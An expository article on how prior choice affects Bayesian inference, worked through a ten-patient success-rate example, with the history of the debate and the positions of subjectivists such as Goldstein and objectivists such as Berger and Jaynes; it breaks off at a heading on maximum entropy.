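# Subjective and Objective Priors in Bayesian Inference, and How Much the Choice Matters in Practice

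## What a prior does in a Bayesian analysis

Bayesian inference uses probability to express uncertainty about unknown quantities, such as the success rate of a treatment or the effect of a tax on smoking. An analyst starts with a probability distribution over the quantity's possible values, called the prior. After collecting data, the analyst uses Bayes' theorem, a rule of elementary probability, to revise the prior into a new distribution, called the posterior.

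Bayesians agree on the theorem but disagree about where the prior should come from. Some use a subjective prior, which represents what a particular person or group believes. Others derive an objective prior from a formal rule, so that two analysts with the same model and data get the same answer. Many working statisticians do neither and use whatever prior is customary or easy to compute with. Whether the choice affects the final answer depends on the problem, and a small example shows why.

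### Three successes in ten patients

Suppose a treatment succeeds in 3 of 10 patients. The unknown quantity, θ, is the proportion of all such patients in whom it would succeed. If patients respond independently, the probability of exactly 3 successes in 10 is

120 × θ³ × (1 − θ)⁷

where 120 is the number of ways to pick the three. Seen as a function of θ, with the data held fixed, this expression is the likelihood. It equals 0.267 at θ = 0.3 and 0.042 at θ = 0.6, so the result was about six times as probable if the true rate is 0.3 as it was if the true rate is 0.6. That is a comparison between two values of θ. It gives no probability that θ lies between, say, 0.2 and 0.4, and to get one the analyst needs a prior. Bayes' theorem then combines the two:

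p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

The right side is the likelihood times the prior, divided by a term that is the same for every θ and only makes the total probability equal one. The posterior is therefore proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

The usual prior for a success rate θ is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a + b), and for a given mean it becomes narrower as a + b grows. Multiplying this density by the likelihood adds the exponents, so after s successes and f failures the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + f), also a beta distribution. A prior whose posterior stays in the same family is called conjugate. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives similar update rules for counts and for normally distributed measurements.

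Suppose three analysts use different priors for the same data. The first uses Beta(1, 1), which is flat, meaning that every success rate from 0 to 1 has the same density. Her posterior is Beta(4, 8), with mean 4/12, or 0.333. The second uses Beta(0.5, 0.5), which a formal rule yields for this problem, and gets Beta(3.5, 7.5), with mean 3.5/11, or 0.318. The third is optimistic and uses Beta(12, 8), with mean 0.6. His posterior is Beta(15, 15), with mean 0.500.

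The optimist's answer is so different because his prior carries so much weight. Cook (2026), in *Posterior mean*, rewrites the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed proportion, with weights a + b and s + f. The sum a + b is therefore an effective sample size, the number of patients the prior is worth. Beta(12, 8) is worth 20 patients against the 10 in the study, so the optimist's mean is two thirds of 0.6 plus one third of 0.3. The flat prior is worth only two patients, but it still moves the estimate from the observed 0.300 to a posterior mean of 0.333.

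With 300 successes in 1,000 patients, the observed proportion is the same, but the disagreement nearly disappears. The optimist's 20 notional patients now make up about 2% of the total, and his posterior mean is 312/1,020, or 0.306.

| Prior | Prior mean | Worth in patients | Mean after 3 of 10 | 95% interval | Mean after 300 of 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.11 to 0.61 | 0.300 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
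| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.318 | 0.09 to 0.61 | 0.300 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Beta(12, 8) | 0.6 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.306 | 0.28 to 0.33 |

Under the optimist's prior, a success rate of 0.6 is about 41 times as plausible as a rate of 0.3. The data from ten patients favor 0.3 by a factor of 6.3, which leaves 0.6 still 6.5 times as plausible. Data from a thousand patients with the same proportion of successes favor 0.3 by a factor of 6.3 to the hundredth power, an eighty-digit number, which makes the prior's factor of 41 negligible.

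The table gives 95% credible intervals. Given the model, the prior and the data, θ has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval and a 2.5% probability of lying on each side of it. Software can compute the limits directly for a beta posterior. For quantities without a standard posterior distribution, the analyst can simulate. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, Berger (2004) describes a method he gave a psychiatrist, who used a spreadsheet to estimate the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. The method draws 10,000 sets of values from beta posteriors, computes the quantity of interest for each set, sorts the results and takes the limits from the sorted list.

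A posterior also gives the probability that a claim is true, and in the ten-patient study this probability depends heavily on the prior. The posterior probability that the treatment succeeds more often than it fails (θ > 1/2) is 11% with the flat prior and exactly 50% with the optimist's. From the same data, an analyst using the flat prior would probably drop the treatment, while the optimist would regard the matter as open.

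Setting a and b to zero gives a prior worth no patients, but its density is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which climbs so steeply near 0 and 1 that the area under it is infinite. Such a prior is called improper because it is not a probability distribution. This one is named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, and *Advances in Bayesian Modeling* (2025) lists it beside the other two standard choices for the problem. With 3 successes and 7 failures, the posterior is an ordinary Beta(3, 7) with a mean of exactly 0.3. If all ten outcomes had been failures, though, the posterior would have been Beta(0, 10), whose area is still infinite, and the analyst would have had no probabilities to report. An analyst who uses an improper prior therefore has to check that the posterior is proper.

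### A short history

The problem of the ten patients is nearly the same as the one that started Bayesian inference. Bayes posed that problem in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which his friend Richard Price sent to the Royal Society in 1763, after Bayes's death. The problem was to find the chance that an unknown probability lies between two chosen limits, given how often the event has happened and failed to happen. Bayes imagined a ball thrown onto a level table, equally likely to come to rest anywhere. Its position sets the unknown probability, and later throws of a second ball count as successes when they land on one side of it. The flat prior in this example describes how the first ball lands. For an event we know nothing about beforehand, Bayes argued separately that we have no reason to expect any one number of successes in a series of trials more than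 any other. A flat prior has exactly this effect, since it gives each count from 0 to 10 the same probability, one in eleven, before any of the ten patients' results are known.

In an appendix, Price gave the example of a man who knows nothing about a lottery, hears ten blanks drawn for every prize, and guesses that the true ratio of blanks to prizes lies between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1. His chance of being right is 0.077 after 11 draws, 0.25 after 110, and above 0.97 after 11,000, though the last figure uses very slightly different limits.

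Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same method independently in a memoir of 1774. *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) describes the memoir as the method's first widely read presentation. Laplace made the posterior proportional to the likelihood alone, which amounts to using a constant prior. The method became known as inverse probability because it involves reasoning from effects back to causes. Nineteenth-century critics such as George Boole and John Venn objected to the constant prior, but *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?* (Fienberg, 2006) recounts that it remained in use, largely because nobody had a workable alternative.

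Ronald Fisher wrote in 1925 that inverse probability "is founded upon an error, and must be wholly rejected" (quoted in Aldrich, 2008, *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*). He accepted Bayes' theorem where the prior is a known frequency, as it is with the ball on the table, but objected to using a distribution to represent ignorance. In *Inverse Probability*, Fisher (1930) called the constant prior "just as arbitrary as any other could be", because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another.

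The ten-patient example illustrates his point. Someone who knows nothing about θ also knows nothing about θ², the chance that the treatment succeeds in two patients running. If she expresses the same ignorance by spreading her probability evenly over θ² instead, this amounts to a Beta(2, 1) prior for θ. Her posterior mean is then 5/13, or 0.385, compared with 0.333 under the flat prior on θ.

Bayes's argument may escape Fisher's objection, because it concerns the number of successes, which is the same whatever scale one picks for θ. Aldrich reports that A. W. F. Edwards and Stephen Stigler both read it this way. The defence is narrow, because by Fisher's day statisticians also wanted to estimate correlations, regressions and genetic linkage, which have no obvious count to appeal to.

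Fisher's replacements included tests of significance and maximum likelihood, which uses the value that makes the data most probable as its estimate. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added a theory of hypothesis testing and the confidence interval, which guarantees coverage, meaning that a stated share of such intervals contains the true value over repeated data sets. These methods, now called frequentist, need no prior. According to Zabell's *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability* (1989), inverse methods stayed respectable in theory until the 1920s, and then Fisher and Neyman eclipsed them for a quarter of a century.

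Two revivals followed, and they led to the present division among Bayesians. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, kept the idea of a prior for ignorance and tried to repair it. His *Theory of Probability* (1939) gave rules for choosing priors that do not depend on the scale used for the parameter, and Beta(0.5, 0.5) comes from this line of work. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s instead treated probability as a matter of personal belief. Leonard Savage gave their ideas an axiomatic basis in a 1954 book. He showed that a person whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if she held a definite probability distribution and maximised expected utility. On this view, a prior needs no justification beyond the fact that someone holds it.

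Objective and subjective Bayesians both claim Bayes and Laplace as forerunners. Berger, who favours objective priors, points out that both men used constant priors, and that subjective Bayesianism became influential only after nearly two centuries of successful objective practice. Fienberg (2006), in *Does it Make Sense to be an “Objective Bayesian”?*, replied that Laplace defined probability as degree of belief, and that neither man chose his prior to satisfy a demand for objective science. Both are right on the facts they cite. Laplace held a subjective notion of probability but used what would now be called an objective prior, and apparently saw no tension between the two.

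### Where priors come from, and whether it matters

A prior can come from beliefs, formal rules, convenience or the record of earlier studies. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the theory of conjugate priors around 1960, and these priors were attractive partly because they made the calculations tractable. People have chosen priors for convenience ever since, because they simplify the algebra, are customary or are the default in a computer program. Karl Pearson accepted Laplace's method but argued that past experience should help determine the prior.

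The source of a prior doesn't affect the calculation. A Beta(12, 8) prior could be a clinician's honest opinion, the result of a pilot study with 12 successes in 20 patients, or a manufacturer's hopeful guess. After 3 successes in 10 new patients, the posterior mean is 0.500 in all three cases. But a reader has good reason to take it more seriously if the prior came from the pilot study than if it came from the manufacturer, provided the pilot patients resembled the new ones.

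Discussions of priors often confuse how people choose their priors with how often a different but still reasonable prior would change the conclusion. The first question is how many published analyses use beliefs carefully drawn out of an expert, a procedure called elicitation, and how many use a default. Berger's impression is that most of the applied work he sees follows Laplace and Jeffreys, though this is one statistician's impression rather than a count. The second question can be answered with a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other priors and comparing the results, as the table above does. Berger similarly suggests starting with an objective prior to see whether the data "swamp the prior" before taking up an expert's time with elicitation.

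How analysts choose their priors and how much that choice affects their conclusions are separate questions. Every analyst in a field might use the flat prior out of habit, and with a thousand patients per study it would hardly matter. Analysts in another field might elicit every prior with great care but, with ten patients per study, publish conclusions that a second, equally careful expert would have reversed. The prior's influence also depends on the kind of inference. Sosa and colleagues note that Bayesian and frequentist estimates and intervals agree in large samples, but that this agreement does not generally extend to hypothesis tests, where the prior can still matter however much data there is.

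## The subjectivist view: a prior states someone's beliefs

On the subjective view, three analysts who believe different things about a treatment should use different priors, and the difference alone doesn't show that any of them has made a mistake. De Finetti began his treatise on probability by declaring that probability does not exist. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, explains that de Finetti meant probability exists only in the minds of individuals.

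Much of the recent argument comes from a 2006 exchange in the journal *Bayesian Analysis*. Michael Goldstein of Durham University defended subjective priors, Berger defended objective ones, and other statisticians, including Joseph Kadane and Anthony O'Hagan, commented on both. The subjectivists relied on two older results by de Finetti, one about betting and one about sequences of similar events.

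### Coherence and the Dutch book

De Finetti measured a person's probability for an event by the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Her probabilities are coherent if they allow no Dutch book, which is a set of bets at her own prices that would guarantee her a loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone who has a degree of belief of 0.51 that a statement is true and also 0.51 that it is false. She would pay $0.51 for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells her both collects $1.02 and pays out $1, so she loses two cents either way. If her two degrees of belief added up to 0.98, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her instead, and she would again lose two cents. She avoids a sure loss only if her degrees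 of belief add up to exactly 1, as the axioms of probability require.

A similar argument covers learning from data. Suppose an analyst holds the flat prior on a treatment's success rate. Before the trial starts, she gives the first patient a 1/2 chance of success, and she gives the first two patients a 1/3 chance of both succeeding. By Bayes' theorem, a success in the first patient should raise her probability for the second to 2/3. She announces that she will leave it at 1/2. A bookmaker can then offer her these trades, all at prices she considers fair:

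- He sells her, for $4, a ticket that pays $12 if both patients succeed.
- He buys from her, for $3, a ticket that pays $6 if the first patient succeeds.
- If the first patient does succeed, he buys from her, for $6, a ticket that pays $12 if the second patient succeeds.

If the first patient fails, she has paid $4 and received $3, so she has lost $1. If the first patient succeeds, she receives another $6 but owes $6 on the ticket she sold on that patient. The two $12 tickets cancel out, and she has again lost $1.

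Kadane's first reason for preferring the personal view, in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?* (2006), is that avoiding sure loss explains why the axioms of probability are what they are, which the classical treatments leave unexplained. Conversely, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that someone whose prices obey the axioms is safe from a sure loss, at least over a finite number of bets.

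Taken literally, the argument has gaps. An incoherent person can refuse to bet. She might even profit, because if a bookmaker took the other side of each trade, she would be sure to gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also showed that the argument can be repaired by assuming that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. Betting prices also depend partly on how much someone needs the money in the circumstances where the ticket pays. Nau says this is why most authors from Savage onward have tried to separate beliefs from values. The argument is more convincing if the sure loss is treated only as a symptom of inconsistency. Someone who values a certain dollar at $1.02 has contradicted herself even if nobody bets against her.

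Coherence governs how one person's probabilities fit together. It can't settle the disagreement in the ten-patient example, because all three analysts there were coherent.

### What de Finetti's theorem proves about priors

A prior on a success rate θ is puzzling for someone who denies that objective probabilities exist, since nobody ever observes θ. De Finetti started instead from the patients' outcomes. A person regards outcomes as exchangeable if the probability she assigns to a series of them depends only on how many successes it contains, not on their order. For instance, she gives success-failure-failure the same probability as failure-failure-success.

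His representation theorem concerns yes-or-no outcomes in a series that could go on forever. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, summarises it: exchangeable beliefs about such a series are equivalent to a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. For any particular sequence of n outcomes with s successes,

p(sequence) = ∫ θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n−s) dF(θ)

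where F is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. The expression inside the integral is the likelihood of that sequence, and F does the work of a prior. Anyone who judges the patients exchangeable therefore has the same beliefs about them as someone who holds a prior on θ and treats the outcomes as independent once θ is known. Her F is her distribution for the proportion of successes in the long run.

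The theorem makes priors easier to discuss, because any prior on θ is also a set of predictions about patients. The flat prior gives every possible count of responses among ten patients a one in eleven chance, including zero. Under the optimist's prior, the chance of no responses is 0.1%. A clinician who thinks one in eleven is far too high for that result has a reason to reject the flat prior without having to think about θ.

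But the theorem doesn't determine which F to use, since every distribution on the interval qualifies. It also requires a judgement of exchangeability, which someone might reasonably refuse to make. If surgeons improve with practice, later patients will do better than earlier ones, so the order matters. The theorem also doesn't hold exactly for short series. Suppose a box contains one red and one white ball, and someone draws both. Red-white and white-red are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But red-red and white-white are impossible, and no mixture of independent coin tosses rules out both.

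### The tea taster and the psychic

Goldstein compares two experiments in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* to show why science needs personal judgements. Joan says she can tell whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. An experimenter prepares ten cups, flipping a coin each time to decide the order, and Joan gets nine right. Harry says he can forecast coin flips by extrasensory perception (ESP), and he also gets nine out of ten right.

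If p is the probability of a correct answer, the likelihood is 10 × p⁹ × (1 − p) in both cases. A standard significance test or confidence interval would also be the same for both. But Goldstein would be fairly convinced by Joan and unconvinced by Harry. To express this in a Bayesian analysis, he needs a prior probability that the person is only guessing, and a prior for p if they are not.

Suppose that for anyone with a real ability, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1. A score of nine is then 18.5 times as probable for someone with a real ability as for a guesser. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, is the same for Joan and Harry.

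| Claim | Judge | Probability of a real ability before the test | After 9 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan can taste the difference | Someone with an open mind | 50% | 95% |
| Harry has ESP | A believer in ESP | 30% | 89% |
| Harry has ESP | A sceptic | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Some people do think like the believer. Goldstein used the example in teaching for years because he thought the contrast was self-evident, until he realised that some of his students found it perfectly reasonable that Harry might have such powers.

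A frequentist wouldn't have to believe Harry either. She could demand a stricter test of him than of Joan, or dismiss the result as a fluke. Subjectivists claim that this judgement should be part of the calculation, where other people can see and dispute it.

Goldstein's own analysis is more detailed. He would assess the probability that ESP exists, the probability that Harry has it if it does, and the probability that Harry is cheating or the experiment is flawed. Suppose the sceptic gives 1% to cheating or a flaw and 0.1% to ESP, and expects the same scores under either. After nine correct calls, cheating or a flaw has risen to about 16% and ESP to only 1.6%. However long Harry keeps succeeding, her probability for ESP can't exceed 1 in 11, because cheating or a flaw would produce the same scores and started out ten times as probable. Better controls against cheating might persuade her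 when more coin flips can't.

Berger (2006, *Rejoinder*) drew a different lesson from Harry. His priority was to keep people's opinions about ESP separate from the Bayes factor, which summarises what the data contribute. He conceded that the separation is incomplete, because the Bayes factor also depends on the prior for p. In the example above, the Bayes factor falls from 18.5 to 9.3 if p can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

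### Reporting a community's range of beliefs

Since no single prior would satisfy both the believer and the sceptic, Goldstein proposes reporting posteriors for the range of reasonable priors that scientists in the field hold. He considers a case proven only if the evidence should convince everyone who starts from one of these priors. Otherwise, the analysis shows how much the scientists might still disagree and which assumptions cause the disagreement.

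He recommends doing this before the experiment, to find out whether it could settle anything. Harry's experiment could not, because even if cheating were impossible, ten correct calls out of ten would raise the sceptic's probability only to 16%. She would need 18 out of 18 to pass 95%.

Goldstein (2006), in *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, would reserve "objective" for conclusions that pass this kind of test. He thinks Berger's methods are objective only in style, in that they leave out personal judgements. He also thinks users who see the label will wrongly assume that any reasonable person must accept the result, so he suggests calling the methods "formal Bayes".

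The difficulty is deciding whose beliefs count as "reasonable". If the range includes someone who gives ESP one chance in a billion, almost no feasible experiment will prove the case, but excluding her requires a justification. Goldstein asks for well-sourced judgements from informed people. This helps in fields with established evidence, but it leaves the boundary vague in a field like parapsychology, where experts disagree about what counts as evidence. His proposal works best when the data are strong enough that the exact boundary doesn't matter.

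### Software tests and an oil field

Goldstein also argues that a subjective analysis is the only feasible one for some complicated problems, and he gives two examples from his group's work.

In the first, the group worked with the telecommunications company BT on testing a large software system. There are far more possible tests than anyone could run, so testers have to infer from a few tests how the others would turn out. The group built a network linking possible causes of failure, such as a program wrongly stripping the leading zeroes from a number, to types of test. They put the testers' beliefs into it as probabilities and had a computer choose the tests that would leave the least chance of an undetected fault. A set of eight tests chosen this way was more efficient than a set of 233 designed by the original, very experienced team. The method also found areas of the software that the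 original tests had missed.

The other example concerns oil reservoirs. Engineers have to find simulator settings that reproduce a field's past behaviour, and each run is slow. The Durham group used an emulator, a statistical description of what they expected the simulator to produce at settings they had not yet tried. They combined it with judgements about measurement error and about how the simulator differs from the real reservoir. Their commercial partner reported applying the method to a field with 650 wells and more than a million grid cells, each with several unknown properties. The previous best match had taken a person a year. The new method took 32 runs of four hours each to find a match that was four times as good by the oil company's own measure.

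These results are impressive, but they are weak evidence for elicited priors because both comparisons were with people working largely by hand. The improvement could have come from the automatic choice of tests or runs, the emulator, or the experts' probabilities. To isolate the contribution of the priors, the group would have had to run the same network or emulator with default numbers in place of the experts' and compare the results. Also, reproducing the oil field's past doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

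The software example supports elicitation better, because the testers' knowledge of how such programs fail determined the network's structure as well as its numbers, and no formal rule could have supplied that structure. Berger's experience with complex computer models favors objective priors. He and his colleagues needed some elicitation, but they consistently handled about 15 unknowns objectively for each one they handled subjectively.

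Goldstein's argument is stronger for climate models. A climate model describes a simplified climate, but policy depends on what the real one will do. Somebody has to judge how far the two might differ decades from now, and there are no data yet on that difference.

### Whether science can rest on personal priors

Critics object that science aims at agreement, which personal opinions seem to undermine. Subjectivists reply that other methods also depend on judgement and are less open about it. O'Hagan later developed this point with statisticians from both traditions in *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* (Brownstein, Louis and colleagues, 2019). They note that frequentists use judgement when they choose a model, an estimator or a test statistic. They prefer the word "judgment" to "opinion" because an opinion need not rest on any evidence,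 and they ask for judgements that are informed, carefully considered and transparent.

Kadane adds the moral argument that an analyst who claims objectivity tries to coerce readers into agreement, whereas one who admits that her model is personal has to persuade them that it is reasonable. He also observes that the formal rules for choosing objective priors contradict one another, so recommending one of them is itself a personal judgement.

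Berger raises the serious practical objection that a good elicitation involves long discussions between a statistician and an expert, which a published paper can almost never convey. Most subjective analyses he has seen explain their priors only briefly, so readers have to trust the authors. He finds it much quicker to check an analysis that uses a standard prior with known properties. Kadane's argument shows that authors should fully explain their priors to readers, but if Berger is right about published papers, they seldom do.

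In the abstract of *Science, subjectivity and software*, O'Hagan (2006) used the strongest language in the exchange, calling objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy" and admitting that he had chosen inflammatory words on purpose. He also accepted there that weakly informative priors, which rule out implausible values but contain less information than is available, are essential in practice. According to Berger, O'Hagan uses them to approximate the full subjective analysis he would do if he could.

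The two sides are therefore closer in practice than they sound. Goldstein, too, accepts default priors for large data sets and for problems that don't justify the effort of a full analysis, as long as they approximate what careful judgement would have given. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought Berger and Goldstein would very likely reach similar conclusions from the same data.

### Nobody can state a complete prior

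A full subjective analysis requires more probabilities than anyone can supply. For twenty yes-or-no quantities, a complete joint prior contains more than a million separate probabilities. Goldstein acknowledges that analysts therefore fill in conventional distributions that bear only a limited relation to their beliefs, and the same is then true of the resulting posterior.

His solution is Bayes linear analysis, which needs only means, variances and covariances. For the same twenty quantities, that is 210 numbers: 20 means and 190 covariances, since the variance of a yes-or-no quantity follows from its mean. The method builds on de Finetti's decision to treat expectation, and not probability, as the basic notion. A person can then state the expectations she is able to judge and leave the rest unspecified. If X is the unknown quantity and D the data, the adjusted expectation is

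E_D(X) = E(X) + Cov(X, D) × Var(D)⁻¹ × (D − E(D))

The analyst starts from her prior expectation and moves it in proportion to how far the data differ from what she expected.

Suppose the optimist in the ten-patient example can say only that he expects a success rate of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.107. The covariance between the true rate and the observed proportion is then 0.0114, and the variance of the observed proportion is 0.0343, so the multiplier is one third. The observed proportion was 0.3, which is 0.3 below his expectation. His estimate drops by a third of that difference, to 0.500, the same as the posterior mean from his full Beta(12, 8) prior. The two agree exactly because the posterior mean under a beta prior is a linear function of the data. In other problems, the linear answer is only an approximation.

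But the full analysis also gave the optimist a 50% probability that the treatment succeeds more often than it fails. Bayes linear analysis can't provide that figure, because it depends on the shape of his prior, which he never stated. Berger remarked that Goldstein was hardly giving standard subjective Bayesian analysis a ringing endorsement.

Goldstein makes a more fundamental concession about Bayes' theorem when he says he can't remember a non-trivial Bayesian analysis that went from prior to posterior exactly as the formalism prescribes. The bookmaker in the trial example could exploit the analyst only because she had announced a rule for changing her mind based only on the data. Real people also change their minds when they read new papers, notice oddities in the results or think harder about the problem.

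He therefore treats conditioning, the use of Bayes' theorem to update beliefs, as a model of how beliefs change. He assumes only that if someone is sure she will later prefer one small penalty to another, she should not prefer the other one now. From this he derives

P_t(A) = P(A|B) + R

Here P_t(A) is the probability she will give to A at a later time t, P(A|B) is the conditional probability she calculates today for whichever outcome of B occurs, and R is the remainder. Today she must expect R to average zero, whether or not B occurs. The calculated posterior is thus a forecast of her future opinion, and R is the forecast error. If the optimist calculates 0.500 but then learns that the ten patients were unusually ill, he can settle on a different probability without being incoherent.

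This is a more believable account of how scientists learn, but accepting it means giving up a claim that made the subjective view attractive, namely that Bayes' theorem determines what a rational person should believe once the data are in.

### Coherent but absurd priors

Coherence also allows beliefs that almost everyone would reject. Someone who is 99.9% sure that Harry is psychic breaks no axiom, and neither does someone who gives ESP a probability of zero. The second person will never change her mind, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a prior of zero gives a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (Cook, 2008) explains the usual remedy, which Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. Under this rule, only logical impossibilities get a prior probability of zero. The rule is sensible, but coherence doesn't require it.

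Hájek wrote that de Finetti's position allows states of mind "that we would normally call crazy". Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, replies that this confuses what probabilities are with how people should arrive at them. On his reading, de Finetti thought that probabilities were always subjective, but he also demanded rigorous judgement based on all the available information. This may well answer the objection that de Finetti was too permissive. It also confirms that the betting argument is not enough by itself, since the demand for rigorous judgement doesn't follow from it.

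Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, agrees that all Bayesian work is subjective, but says that calibration should guide it as well as coherence. An analyst is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a probability of 70% happen. Another commentator, Larry Wasserman, made the same point with a hypothetical statistician whose 95% intervals for thousands of physical quantities are nearly all wrong.

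Goldstein answered that he would still choose a series of careful subjective analyses over a series that guaranteed coverage but ignored expert knowledge. He expected his own intervals to be shorter and better centred, and he thought it bizarre to drop his best judgement about one case so that his errors would average out over unrelated ones. He agreed that analysts should monitor whether they achieve this improvement. His confidence in expert judgement is therefore partly an empirical claim, and a poor record of predictions would undermine it.

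He also objects to treating an expert's prior as a measurement that a statistician obtains just by asking. Scientists revise a model, compare it with alternatives and look for signs that it fails, rather than accepting it because an expert likes it, and Goldstein wants them to treat priors the same way. An analyst who did so would have trouble defending 99.9% for Harry, or zero. But two careful experts could do all this and still arrive at different priors, which Goldstein's account allows.

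## The view that evidence fixes one rational prior

Berger recommends formal rules for choosing priors as good statistical practice. A stronger form of objectivism is the view that rationality itself requires a particular prior given the evidence, so if two careful experts have the same evidence but different priors, at least one of them must be making a mistake.

### Keynes and Carnap

The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, like proof but weaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* calls this the logical concept of probability. On this view, logic determines how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, regardless of what anyone believes. Ramsey objected that he couldn't perceive these logical relations and suspected that nobody else could either.

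The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate rational priors. If a treatment can succeed or fail in each of ten patients, there are 1,024 possible sequences of results. Giving every sequence the same probability makes learning impossible, because the next patient's chance of success stays at 1/2 whatever happened to the others. In 1950, Carnap preferred to give every number of successes the same probability and divide it equally among the sequences with that number, which is equivalent to Bayes's flat prior.

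Both rules treat the possibilities in some set equally, but logic doesn't determine which set to use. By 1952, Carnap had described a family of rules. For yes-or-no outcomes, they put the next patient's chance of success at (s + k/2)/(n + k) after s successes in n patients. The larger k is, the more slowly the estimate moves away from 1/2 as data come in. After 3 successes in 10 patients, k = 2 gives 0.333, the same as the flat prior, and k = 20 gives 0.433. Carnap allowed practical considerations to guide the choice of k, so his logic no longer produced a single answer.

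### The principle of indifference

Carnap's rules are versions of what Keynes named the principle of indifference. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) quotes Keynes's statement of it: if we know of no reason to favor one of several alternatives, they have equal probabilities. The principle works well for cards and dice, but Fisher's objection about scales applies when the quantities are continuous.

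Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 cm, and we know nothing else about them. If we spread our probability evenly over the length of the side, the chance that the side is below 1/2 cm is 1/2. But any such cube has a volume below 1/8 cubic cm, so if we spread our probability evenly over volume, the chance is 1/8. If we spread it evenly over the area of a face, the chance is 1/4.

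In *Indifference*, van Fraassen (1989) uses a similar factory to argue that the principle undermines itself. It appeals to the idea that equivalent problems should have the same answer, yet it gives different answers to one problem described in different words. Many writers reply that the problem is ill-posed until someone specifies which quantity is uniformly distributed. Van Fraassen answers that this abandons the principle, which was meant to fill in such missing information.

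### Jaynes's appeal to invariance

The physicist Edwin Jaynes agreed that intuitions about which events are equally likely are unreliable. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he proposed applying indifference to whole problems rather than to events. If two problems leave someone in the same state of knowledge, she should give both the same answer. Anything the problem leaves unspecified, such as the unit of measurement, should therefore make no difference to the solution.

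He tested this on a puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? It is longer if its midpoint lies within half a radius of the center. Spreading probability evenly over the midpoint's distance from the center gives 1/2, over the midpoint's position inside the circle gives 1/4, and over the points where the chord meets the circle gives 1/3.

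Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto the circle. The puzzle doesn't specify the viewer's orientation or the circle's size or position, and he used each omission in turn:

- Since orientation doesn't matter, the probability density of the midpoint can depend only on its distance r from the center.
- Since size doesn't matter, the density must be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive number q. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. This rules out the distribution behind the answer 1/3 but allows 1/2 (q = 1) and 1/4 (q = 2).
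- Since position doesn't matter, a straw that crosses two slightly shifted circles must give matching probabilities for both. Only q = 1 achieves this, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched his predicted distribution.

Drory shows that the result depends on making the chords with straws. He stood a stick upright at a random point on the circle's edge and let it fall. One stick can now make chords on two circles only if both pass through that point, so changing the circle's position is a different mathematical transformation. The same three symmetries then give 1/3. Of Drory's 700 drops, 363 fell across the circle, and 123 of those (34%) made a long chord. He also derives 1/4 from the same symmetries for darts that pick out the chord's midpoint. Invariance can therefore determine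 the right distribution only if we already know how the chords are produced.

Invariance only partly solves the cube problem. If the unit of length is irrelevant, the prior density must be proportional to 1/x, which gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100. Van Fraassen calculates that for cubes with sides between 1 and 3 cm, the probability of a side below 2 cm is 0.631, whether one works with length or area. But for sides between 0 and 1 cm, this prior is improper because it puts infinite weight near zero. The original problem still has no answer, because the probability of a side below 1/2 cm depends on where the smallest sides are cut off. It is 0.70 if sides below 0.1 cm are excluded, and 0.90 if only those below 0.001 cm are excluded.

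The same prior gives conflicting answers for a mixture of water and wine. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of liquid, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least 5 cc is water. Van Fraassen, following the philosopher Peter Milne, gets 0.267 by applying the 1/x rule to the proportion of water, and 0.5 by applying it to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes admitted that he didn't see how to apply his method unambiguously to a problem of this kind. He suggested that the problem might leave so much unspecified that no solution could satisfy every invariance.

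He still thought it would be a mistake to reject indifference altogether, because James Clerk Maxwell had used it to predict the viscosity of gases correctly. That prediction is good evidence that symmetry arguments are useful in physics. But as van Fraassen says, their success depends on whether nature has the assumed symmetries, which is an empirical matter.

### Maximum entropy and the loaded die

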